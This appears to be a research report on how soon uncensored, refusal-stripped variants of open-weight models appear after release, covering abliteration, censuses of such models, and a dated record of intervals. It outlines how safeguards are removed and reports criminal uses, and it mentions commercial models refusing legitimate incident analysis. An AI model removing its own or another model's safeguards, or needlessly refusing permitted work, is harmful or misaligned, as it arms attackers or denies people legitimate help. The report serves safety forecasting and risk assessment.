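# How soon modified and uncensored versions follow the release of an open-weight AI model, and how to forecast it

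## What are open-weight models, and what do people change in them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them. Other people then publish altered copies, some of which are "uncensored", meaning roughly that they no longer refuse. The time between a model's release and its first uncensored copy varies by model, and anyone who wants to predict it must first define which altered copies count as uncensored.

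### Weights, services and downloads

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns during training. A language model predicts the next piece of text by multiplying and adding with these numbers. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A popular small model has about 8 billion of them. The software that does the arithmetic is public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. Most developers don't release their training data, which is why "open-weight" does not mean the same as "open-source", though people often use the terms interchangeably.

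Most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a company's service, which processes their requests on the company's computers. The company can screen and log requests, close a user's account or replace the model overnight. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, even without an internet connection, and its developer can neither see the requests nor recall the file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers joint guidance in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn companies that the provider's filters and monitoring usually don't come with the download. The only safeguard included is any caution the model learned in training, which is stored in weights that the downloader can change.

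Much of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website for models and data. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Each model has a repository, which Hugging Face's *Repositories* describes as a place to store and share files and track changes to them. The repository's front page is the model card, a text file that describes the model's purpose, training and limitations. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the maker can also name the model they started from, and the site then infers whether the new model is a quantized version, an adapter, a finetune or a merge. Makers can leave that field blank, and none of the four labels concerns refusals.

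### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is any published model that someone made from another model, called the source model. Some derivatives take much more work to make than others.

A repackaged copy takes the least work to make. Its maker compresses or converts the weights to run on other hardware or software, without training the model further. The usual form of compression, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Reducing eight billion weights from 16 bits each to 4 shrinks them from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The answers may get a little worse, but the model's knowledge and refusals stay much the same. Hugging Face suggests that developers upload such copies for users with limited computing power. Many are GGUF files, a format that suits consumer machines.

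An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only with its source model. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The maker leaves an original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows hold about 131,000 in total. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a page from an online course, recommends publishing the adapter by default and naming the exact source model alongside it. The maker can also add the adapter into the source weights and publish a full-size model, which is more convenient to run.

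A fine-tune is made by training a model further on new examples, such as medical questions or dialogue in a certain style, which can change every weight. (LoRA is a low-compute way of fine-tuning, so the categories overlap.) The model keeps its size, layout and most of what it knew, but its refusals may change. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, even harmless training data weakened a model's safety training (cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

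A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one model, for example by averaging them. This takes little computing because it requires no training, but nobody can do it until the source models are finished. The merged model usually keeps the layout of its source models, and its behaviour is a mixture of theirs. If one of them no longer refuses requests, the merged model may not refuse them either.

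An uncensored variant is a derivative that someone has altered so that it refuses fewer requests than its source model. The term applies whatever the technique, so the variant may be an adapter, a fine-tune or a merge, and other people may then make repackaged copies of it. It keeps the source model's size and most of its skills. Uncensored variants used to take more expertise to make than any other kind of derivative, but automated tools have cut the work sharply since late 2025.

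Models learn to refuse requests late in training. Developers gather judgments about which of several answers is better, then adjust the weights until the model helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. The standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. Abliteration is a family of methods that edit a model's weights to suppress its refusals without full retraining. Its scientific origin is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which traced refusal in 13 open chat models to one pattern in each model's internal activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes different patterns for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core.

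Unmodified models comply with some unsafe requests, and uncensored variants comply with many more, though not all. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. The true gap may be somewhat different, because the scoring counted garbled answers as refusals and 20 models are a small sample of the thousands available.

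### Four things people call "uncensored"

"Uncensored" most commonly describes a model that refuses less, whatever the subject. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the company 10a Labs, uses a similar definition. It covers techniques that deliberately remove refusals in a model's weights and excludes the external filters that a company might run around a model.

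"Uncensored" can also refer to removing political censorship. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, repeated Communist Party messaging on subjects that China censors. The American company Perplexity trained the model further to stop this, using about 300 censored topics and 40,000 prompts, and published the weights as R1 1776 on February 18, 2025, as TestingCatalog reported. eWeek describes a test question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model gave the official Chinese position, while R1 1776 discussed the shares. R1 1776 is a derivative with altered weights and is less evasive, but Perplexity aimed to remove political censorship, not to make the model help with fraud or malware.

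Other fine-tunes are for sexual content or for playing a character. Many of them refuse less than their source models, but their makers want a style of writing, and a role-play model may keep most of its refusals on other subjects. Surveys can easily confuse these models with ones modified to remove refusals. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face with keywords that included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 repositories in that study may be character models whose makers weren't trying to reduce refusals.

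Finally, people use the word for a prompt. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded request that gets an unmodified model to comply; WXXI News mentions requests written as poems. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a company that hosts the model can often block a known jailbreak. Someone who packages such a prompt with an unmodified model has made at most a repackaged copy.

The rest of this report uses "uncensored variant" only for a derivative with altered weights whose maker set out to reduce refusals in general. An adapter can qualify. R1 1776 does not, and neither does a role-play fine-tune unless its maker also set out to remove refusals. The term also excludes models that refuse less only as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning or compression. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, and R1 1776 might well count under a loosely worded forecasting question.

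### Who makes them, and why

The producers of uncensored models are mostly individuals and small teams, as far as Sokhansanj could judge from account names. Garcia and colleagues found at least 1,055 producers behind the 3,471 original uncensored models they identified from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these producers, 61% had published just one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total. Largely different people compress and repackage the results, since only 24% of the producers do both. Businesses also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a well-known hobbyist producer to make an uncensored version of a model by the French company Mistral.

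Some makers of uncensored models act on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. Weidmann also fears that only the powerful will have unrestricted models.

Others are tired of needless refusals, and the best-documented case comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate work,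 but weaker evidence that defenders need uncensored variants, since the staff named the ordinary GLM-5.2 and it was enough.

Uncensored models have other legitimate uses. The security executive Noam Schwartz told NPR that models without guardrails help catch bad actors and aid cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police may use them to simulate possible attacks. Writers want them for fiction that ordinary chatbots refuse to write, much of it sexual. Garcia and colleagues examined 1,643 public software projects that use uncensored models and classified 92 as sexual role-play or storytelling.

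They also classed 411 of those projects, or 25%, as openly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. No human checked the classification, and it covers only published code, which criminals have little reason to share. Since the models run on private machines, nobody has a proper count of what people ask them, and the remaining evidence is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another who was planning scam calls.

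### Who needs the forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, but that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do it. Once someone publishes an uncensored variant, those users can download it instead of removing the safeguards themselves. The interval from the release (the moment anyone can download the weights) to the first uncensored variant therefore matters.

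Before releasing a model, developers need an estimate of how soon modified versions will follow. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an altered copy could become, and concluded that the danger was not "substantially" greater than that of existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of abliterated versions followed the release. Such testing is now standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. These tests show how dangerous an altered copy could be, and a forecast adds how soon to expect one. A developer that expects an uncensored variant within days has to judge the release as if the refusals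 were already gone, while one that expects a delay of months could use the time to warn the people most exposed.

Those people, especially the defenders of computer systems, can use the interval to prepare. Hugging Face concluded after its own break-in that defenders should have a capable model vetted and running before an incident. Defenders can use the forecast to estimate when everyone else will have an unrestricted copy, but not when the first attacker will, because an attacker can make one privately.

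*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. It advised the government to build its capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew. An agency that watches for dangerous releases needs to know how much time it will have between noticing a model and the appearance of uncensored copies. In late April 2026, members of the US House attended a demonstration of abliterated models.

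Forecasting tournaments score entrants on the probabilities they gave to future events once the outcomes are clear, so the questions need precise wording. An organizer might ask whether an uncensored version of a named model will appear on Hugging Face by a certain Friday. When the deadline is that close, the wording can matter as much as the record of past releases. If an entrant has R1 1776 in mind and the organizer has abliteration in mind, they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the event had happened.

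## How is the time to the first uncensored version measured?

People who agree on what an uncensored variant is can still disagree about how long one took to appear, because both the original release and the variant can be dated in several ways. Most of the dates come from Hugging Face's records, which were not designed for measuring this interval.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The time to the first uncensored version should be measured from the day anyone can download the weights, because outsiders can't alter the model before then. A developer may announce a model on one day, open it to the public as a service on another, and publish the weights later still. Announcement dates are easier to find and work equally well if the weights come out the same day. But if the weights follow two weeks later, counting from the announcement adds two weeks in which nobody outside the company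 could have made a variant.

The clock could stop at any of four events: someone makes a variant on a private machine, uploads it, packages it for ordinary computers, or tests it and shows that it refuses less than its source model. Suppose a developer announces a model on June 1, opens a service on June 4 and publishes the weights on June 15. A hobbyist makes an uncensored variant on June 16 and uploads it on June 17. Someone else compresses it for laptops on June 20, and a researcher publishes a test on June 30. These invented dates give twelve possible readings of the interval, in days:

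| Start | Variant made | Uploaded | Packaged | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 | 16 | 19 | 29 |
| Service opens | 12 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| Weights published | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

A forecasting question that asked whether an uncensored version would appear "within a week" would resolve to yes under three of these readings and no under nine.

The end date can also depend on what counts as a variant. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025, and Perplexity published R1 1776 on February 18, 29 days later. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, lists R1 1776 among the uncensored models with the most likes on Hugging Face. By that classification, the first uncensored version of R1 took at most 29 days to appear. The stricter definition excludes R1 1776, so the time has to be measured to a different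 variant.

The upload is the most practical end point for the measurement because it usually leaves a dated public record, while making a variant leaves none unless the maker describes it. Waiting until someone has compressed the variant is also reasonable, since many people can't run the full-size file. Garcia and colleagues argue in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that a model isn't really available to application developers at scale until someone has compressed it and copied it elsewhere. The download figures in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggest that compression matters less for small models. Compressed copies made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card without compression. Ordinary users may be unable to run a model many times that size unless someone compresses it.

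### Faults in the repository records

Researchers usually date a variant by the creation date of its Hugging Face repository. Hugging Face's documentation defines this as the date the repository was created, which can be earlier than the date the public could first see it. If a maker creates a private repository and spends a week uploading and testing before opening it to everyone, the variant seems to have appeared a week early and the measured interval is too short. In an extreme case, the variant could seem older than its source model's release. The source model's developer can also prepare its repository privately, which makes the interval too long if the researcher starts from that repository's creation date. A dated announcement or an archived copy of the page is better evidence of when the public got access.

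Hugging Face began storing creation dates for repositories on March 2, 2022, and all older repositories carry that date. This probably explains why the study by Lin and colleagues dates the first 36 uncensored models to March 2, 2022. Their examples include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. Few forecasts today will depend on models that old, but a historical average that included them would be wrong by many months.

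Deleted repositories can make the interval look longer than it was. If a model's first uncensored variant is deleted, researchers who search later will measure to the earliest surviving one instead. After Garcia and colleagues had collected their data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. Uploading the same weights again under another account has a similar effect, because the new repository gets a new creation date. Renaming matters mainly because researchers search by name. They may miss a variant that has dropped "uncensored" from its name, and they may assume that a model that added the word later was uncensored from the start.

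Because the source-model tag is optional, researchers can't always trace a variant to its source. Garcia and colleagues could not trace 777 of their 12,360 repositories (6.3%), most of them repackaged copies of models with invented names. Someone searching by tag would miss such a variant and might record the release as an open case, meaning one with no uncensored variant so far. Searching by name instead brings in the wrong models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1. An uncensored version of it has "DeepSeek-R1" in its name, although it is not a modified version of R1 itself.

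Download counts are an unreliable measure of when a variant began to matter, because they don't show how many people downloaded it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request to certain files, including requests that only ask for a file's details without fetching it. One person can also add many downloads by running a model on a fresh rented computer each time. Hugging Face sells organizations more detailed logs for their own models, but outsiders can't use these to count the users of someone else's variant. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post about an abliterated Qwen model, confuses downloads with people when it first gives the model's downloads as around 216,000 and later says that 216,000 people downloaded it.

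Download counts are even less useful for timing. Sokhansanj could get figures only for the past month or for all time, and found none for 837 of the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The all-time figure can also fall from one day to the next. In the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, someone recommends treating such falls as revisions to the counter. Nobody can tell when a variant reached 1,000 downloads unless someone was recording the count at the time.

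### What the three censuses counted

Three research projects have tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Their totals are far apart, mainly because they counted different things.

| Census | Data up to | How it found models | Main total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Searches, then a graph of how models are related | 11,598 | Variants, repackaged copies and some unmodified models |
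| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Keyword search | 8,608 | Variants, repackaged copies and probably some role-play models |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Keyword search and crawls of known producers, then an AI classifier | 3,471 | Original uncensored models only |

Sokhansanj's method was the simplest. A program searched names, tags and model cards for 18 terms such as "uncensored", "unfilter" and "dealign", then removed image generators, speech systems and other models that don't produce text. It kept doubtful cases. The study gives no error rate for this search, and some of the terms are broad. For example, "freed" matches the account name FreedomIntelligence, which the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows among the largest providers. The search may have collected some models only because of that name.

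Garcia and colleagues found 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything published by 15 prolific producers. They had GPT-5 sort these into original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges and harmful datasets, and it rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. No human checked its decisions, so the error rate of the final 3,471 is unknown. The rejections suggest that a keyword count without a second filter, like Sokhansanj's, could be well above the true number.

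Lin and colleagues tried to find models whose own pages reveal little. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets, and linked each one to whatever its maker had built it from. Software turned each item's description into a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then recalculated each item's numbers from those of its neighbours:

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a table of weights that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is u's share of item v's attention. The shares add up to 1. The network uses the result to estimate the probability that a model is uncensored. If a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but names a toxic training dataset, the link to that dataset can reveal that the model is uncensored.

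The researchers tested the network on 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored. They trained it on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. Precision (the share of positive results that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) both averaged about 98.9%. Keyword matching classified 74.2% of the same models correctly.

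The graph method is probably less accurate in practice than those figures suggest, because the examples were easy to classify. The uncensored ones came from a directory of uncensored models or had an "uncensored" tag, while the others came from official organizations that described their safety training. The definition was also broad. It included any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone had removed them. The list's most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified model that Mistral released without moderation. By that definition, the time to Mistral 7B's first uncensored version was zero.

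The totals are much closer when they count similar kinds of models. Adding the 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges to the 3,471 originals gives 12,182 models. Some of the remaining gap comes from the different dates covered, since the count by Garcia and colleagues excludes models from before 2024 but includes the months after automated tools had raised production. Lin and colleagues found more models than Sokhansanj despite finishing two months earlier, probably because they also searched for terms such as "NSFW" and included unmodified models.

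All three projects counted the variants that appeared each month or quarter without matching each one to its source model's release date, so their totals don't show how long the first uncensored version took. Sokhansanj noticed that bursts of new variants seemed to follow major releases, but this is only a loose impression, and one of the dates behind it is wrong. The paper puts the release of Qwen2 in June or July 2023, before even the original Qwen 7B, which Lin and colleagues date to August of that year. Starting from variants also leaves out every release that never got one, so an average based on these lists alone would make uncensored versions look faster and more certain than they are.

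Sokhansanj published data and scripts that could support a better measurement, and the records the scripts collect include creation times. A researcher could start with a list of releases, find the exact time each set of weights became public, and then look for the earliest variant that qualifies. This would take a lot of checking by hand because of the faults in the tags and dates.

One catalogue, abliteration.org, may do something close to this. Its operator, the Estonian company Catyonic OÜ, says that it tracks more than 15,000 abliterated models by over 3,600 authors, refreshes the list every hour and measures "reaction time to new base models". Hourly checks could catch variants that their makers later delete, and could show when a private repository became public. But the company's public description of the catalogue doesn't include any reaction times or explain how they are calculated,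 including whether the clock starts at the announcement or the release of the weights, and how releases with no variant are treated. Forecasters therefore can't use the catalogue as evidence of how long the interval usually is. The catalogue also counts repackaged models as "abliterated", so its total isn't comparable with the 3,471 originals.

### Does a labelled variant really refuse less?

A label such as "abliterated" describes what the maker tried to do. Checking whether it worked means giving the variant and its source model the same requests and comparing the answers. Researchers have done this for very few models, and even the best-known result exists in two versions.

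Garcia and colleagues cite Sokhansanj for the finding that uncensored models comply with 74.1% of unsafe requests, but the published paper gives 80.0%. The lower figure comes from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which tested the same 25 models but used a different AI model to judge whether each answer complied. The preprint's judge was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. For the paper published in October, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five AI judges with those labels. The original judge matched the labels on compliance in 89.0% of cases, and GPT-5 matched them in 99.7%. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average compliance rate rose to 80.0% for modified models but barely changed for unmodified ones, from 18.8% to 19.2%.

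The change of judge probably explains most of the difference, and 80.0% is the better figure, although the hand labels all came from one person. The journal published a two-page notice about *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in January 2026, and anyone quoting the numbers should check it.

Some variants are weaker than the averages suggest. In the preprint, a version of Nemotron 51B (an Nvidia model based on Llama) labeled "abliterated" complied with only 35% of the unsafe requests, while the unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 41%. The exact Nemotron score is somewhat uncertain because it came from the less accurate judge. The scores in the published paper were closer together, which suggests that the Nemotron variant did better there.

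Even a score of 35% doesn't prove that the abliteration failed, because Sokhansanj didn't test the unmodified Nemotron. If the original complied with only 5% of requests, the abliteration made a big difference. The preprint does compare a few other models before and after abliteration. Compliance rose from 4% to 67% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 12% to 82% for the 32-billion version. For DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, it rose only from 41% to 59%, or about nine more requests out of 50, and that gap might shrink or grow with different questions.

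The choice of questions and scoring can change the result as much as the choice of judge. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69.3% without refusing, compared with 23.1% for the ordinary models. The researchers counted any answer that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases as compliance, so gibberish could pass, whereas Sokhansanj counted gibberish as refusal. The uncensored models answered 89.1% of the requests about malware but only 39.8% of those about adult content, so the same variant could count as uncensored on a test of one subject and not on a test of the other.

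A variant that never refuses may still be of little use if the editing has damaged it. This doesn't seem to happen often, since only about 3% of the modified models' answers in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were errors or nonsense. The damage can be greater on some tests than on others. In *what does abliteration actually cost*, abliteration lowered a Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge exam from 84.4% to 83.8%, and its score on questions about popular misconceptions from 40.3% to 34.5%.

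Researchers studying past releases can test a variant long after its upload. If they test the same files that the maker uploaded, they can still use the upload date, and they need the test only to decide whether to count the variant. A forecasting question that closes in a week leaves less time for testing. Unless its rules name a test and someone to run it, whoever settles the question will probably have to rely on the label.

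## How soon did uncensored versions follow past releases?

Since at least April 2025, popular models of up to about 30 billion parameters have usually had an uncensored variant within two days of release. Three much larger models released in 2026 each had one within about two weeks, and possibly much sooner. But a 32-billion-parameter model seems to have gone roughly 20 months without one. These figures come from a small record of 20 releases, only ten of which have usable dates for both the release and the variant.

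### Choosing the releases

This record includes a release if a dated page shows either an uncensored variant of it or a search that found none. The fairest method would be to list every main release by a fixed set of developers and then search for the first uncensored variant of each, but neither this record nor any of the three censuses of uncensored models was compiled this way.

This rule favours models that were uncensored quickly. Journalists write about models that lose their safeguards within days, but hardly anyone reports that a model still has no uncensored variant, and listing sites show only variants that exist. The rule also leaves out some models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 and Microsoft's Phi models.

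*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) offers the best protection against this bias. It compared recent models with their predecessors to see whether refusals had become harder to remove. Its ten source models weren't chosen for how quickly they got uncensored variants, and they include the one clearly slow case.

### Small, popular models

The most detailed timeline is for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. It comes from *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), a blog post by EnGenious, a company that sells AI audits. Alibaba announced the model on August 3, 2026, and promised the weights within the week. They reached Hugging Face on Friday, August 14, at 15:00 UTC. An independent uploader published an abliterated version on Saturday, and a GGUF copy for ordinary computers followed on Sunday. By Monday, the Saturday upload had 4,285 downloads.

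The post gives the hour of the release but only the day of the variant, Saturday. If both are in UTC, the variant came 9 to 33 hours after the release. Counted from the announcement, the interval was 12 days. Elsewhere, the post says the refusals were gone "two days later", which contradicts the Saturday date. Saturday is more likely, because the uploader's test results have that date. Even if Saturday is wrong, the downloads show that the public had the variant by Monday, three days after the release.

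Those test results suggest the label was accurate. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 0.0%. With the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, the original model refused between 64% and 99% of requests across seven such sets, while the variant refused between 0% and 6%. General ability changed by no more than 1.3 points. The uploader reported these figures, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

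EnGenious counted three ways around the model's refusals by Monday, but one was a package of prompts and another was the GGUF copy. That left one uncensored variant under the strict definition, which was enough to mark the end of the measured delay.

An uncensored version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b appeared about as quickly a year earlier. OpenAI released the model on August 5, 2025, along with the larger gpt-oss-120b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated*, a listing on the website of the software company PromptLayer, gives August 6 as the creation date of an abliterated version. According to the listing, that version was made from a copy that another group, Unsloth, had already converted to a different number format, so two groups had worked on the model within about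 a day.

That one-day figure could be slightly too short, because the repository may have been private at first. The same doubt applies to most other dates taken from listings.

Two producers each released a variant of a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family two days after the family's release on April 28, 2025. PromptLayer's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* dates a variant of the 30-billion-parameter model to April 30. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Qwen3-8B-abliterated* (2025), a listing by a company that runs open-weight models for customers, gives the same date for the other producer's variant of the 8-billion-parameter model.

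The shortest claimed time is for Google's Gemma 4, released in early April 2026. Weidmann, who created Heretic, said he had removed the model's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times. The claim is plausible, since the newspaper's staff used Heretic to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware. But the 90 minutes covers only making the altered model, and the story doesn't report when, or whether, Weidmann uploaded it.

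The earliest dated upload for Gemma 4 is an uncensored variant of the 31-billion-parameter version. Featherless' *llmfan46/gemma-4-31B-it-uncensored-heretic* (2026) dates it to April 3, at most two days after the model's release. According to the listing, it refused 10 of 100 test requests.

### Very large models

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on the same Friday that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, but it withheld the weights, so outsiders could not modify the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

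GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 25, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. The model has 753 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Qwen3.8-27B, and would fill about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Its size didn't delay repackaging much. By September 2, eight days after the release, noze found compressed copies in at least five formats, including three independent versions in one of them.

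Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by the AI company Anthropic, that uncensored variants also appeared "within days", which could mean two days or eight. The firmest later evidence comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), who reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down an abliterated GLM-5.3 in early October. A variant was therefore public less than seven weeks after the release, even if Anthropic's wording was loose.

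The first uncensored variant of GLM-5.3 may have mattered less than usual, because an attacker with the right prompt could often get past the original model's safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues did so between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Removing the safeguards still made a difference. Stokel-Walker notes that the model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests by Anthropic's researchers.

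The dates for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are even less precise. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights later that month, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. By August 2, Uniboshi had listed an abliterated version, *Kimi-K3-Abliterated-V1*, on Hugging Face. That date comes from a search index's copy of the page, so the upload may have been earlier. If the weights came out no earlier than July 21, the interval was at most 12 days, and it was at most two if they came out on July 31.

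The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October and planned to publish the weights by November 4. It put the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. By November 11, Stokel-Walker had found a producer advertising an "unrestricted" version. That was within a week of the release if Moonshot published the weights on November 4, or within a few more days if it published them earlier.

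An advertisement is weaker evidence than a file that someone has downloaded and tested. An uncensored K3.1 Pro might be less useful for hacking than some users expect, because Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material, and making a model refuse less doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without such precautions.

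DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, has no usable interval because Perplexity's R1 1776 doesn't meet the strict definition and no other variant of the full-size model has a confirmed date.

### A model that waited

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025. The model is about the same size as the larger Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which got variants within two days. Yet *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found no public abliteration of it by anyone else as of November 2026. The study's other nine source models all had public derivatives with their refusals removed.

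The wait for OLMo 2 32B lasted about 20 months. It ended when the study's author, who needed variants for an experiment, published five abliterated versions, each made with a different method. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can download them, because the site approves requests automatically and only records who requested access. All five methods produced a model to publish, which suggests that nobody had tried earlier, or at least that nobody had shared the result.

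The true interval may be shorter than 20 months, because the search could have missed an earlier uncensored version. The study reports only that it found no public *abliteration*, so it may have overlooked an uncensored fine-tune. Someone could also have uploaded a variant and later deleted it.

There may be many more cases like this one. The study covers well-known families, which are more likely than obscure models to attract people who make uncensored variants. If one model in ten from these families had no uncensored version until a researcher made one, the share is probably higher among obscure models, but nobody has measured it.

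The oldest case in the record is an uncensored version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that one of them, FreedomGPT, ran on a model called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The study appeared in January 2024, so the variant existed within about six months of Llama 2's release. It may well have existed within days, but the study was tracing what criminals used and did not record the upload date.

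### The dated record

The table lists the ten releases with usable dates, along with DeepSeek-R1. "No later than" means the variant existed by that date and may be older.

| Source model | Parameters | Weights released | First known variant | Interval | Precision | Source for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7–70 billion | July 2023 | January 2024 | About 6 months at most | No later than | *Malla* |
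| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | January 20, 2025 | None with a date | Unknown | None | None |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | March 2025 | November 2026 | About 20 months; open case until then | Month | *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | April 28, 2025 | April 30, 2025 | 2 days | Day | Featherless |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | April 28, 2025 | April 30, 2025 | 2 days | Day | PromptLayer |
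| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | August 5, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | 1 day | Day | PromptLayer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Early April 2026 | April 3, 2026 | 2 days at most | Day | Featherless |
| Kimi K3 | Very large | Late July 2026 | August 2, 2026 | 12 days at most | No later than | Uniboshi |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 billion | August 14, 2026 | August 15, 2026 | 9 to 33 hours | Day | EnGenious |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | August 25, 2026 | No exact date | "Within days" | Approximate | Fasano and colleagues |
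| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | By November 4, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | About a week at most | No later than | Stokel-Walker |

Nine more releases have an uncensored variant but no usable figure for how long it took to appear. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* covers six of them, but shows only that variants of Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Olmo 3.1 existed by November 2026. Stokel-Walker mentions an abliterated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that was online by November 11.

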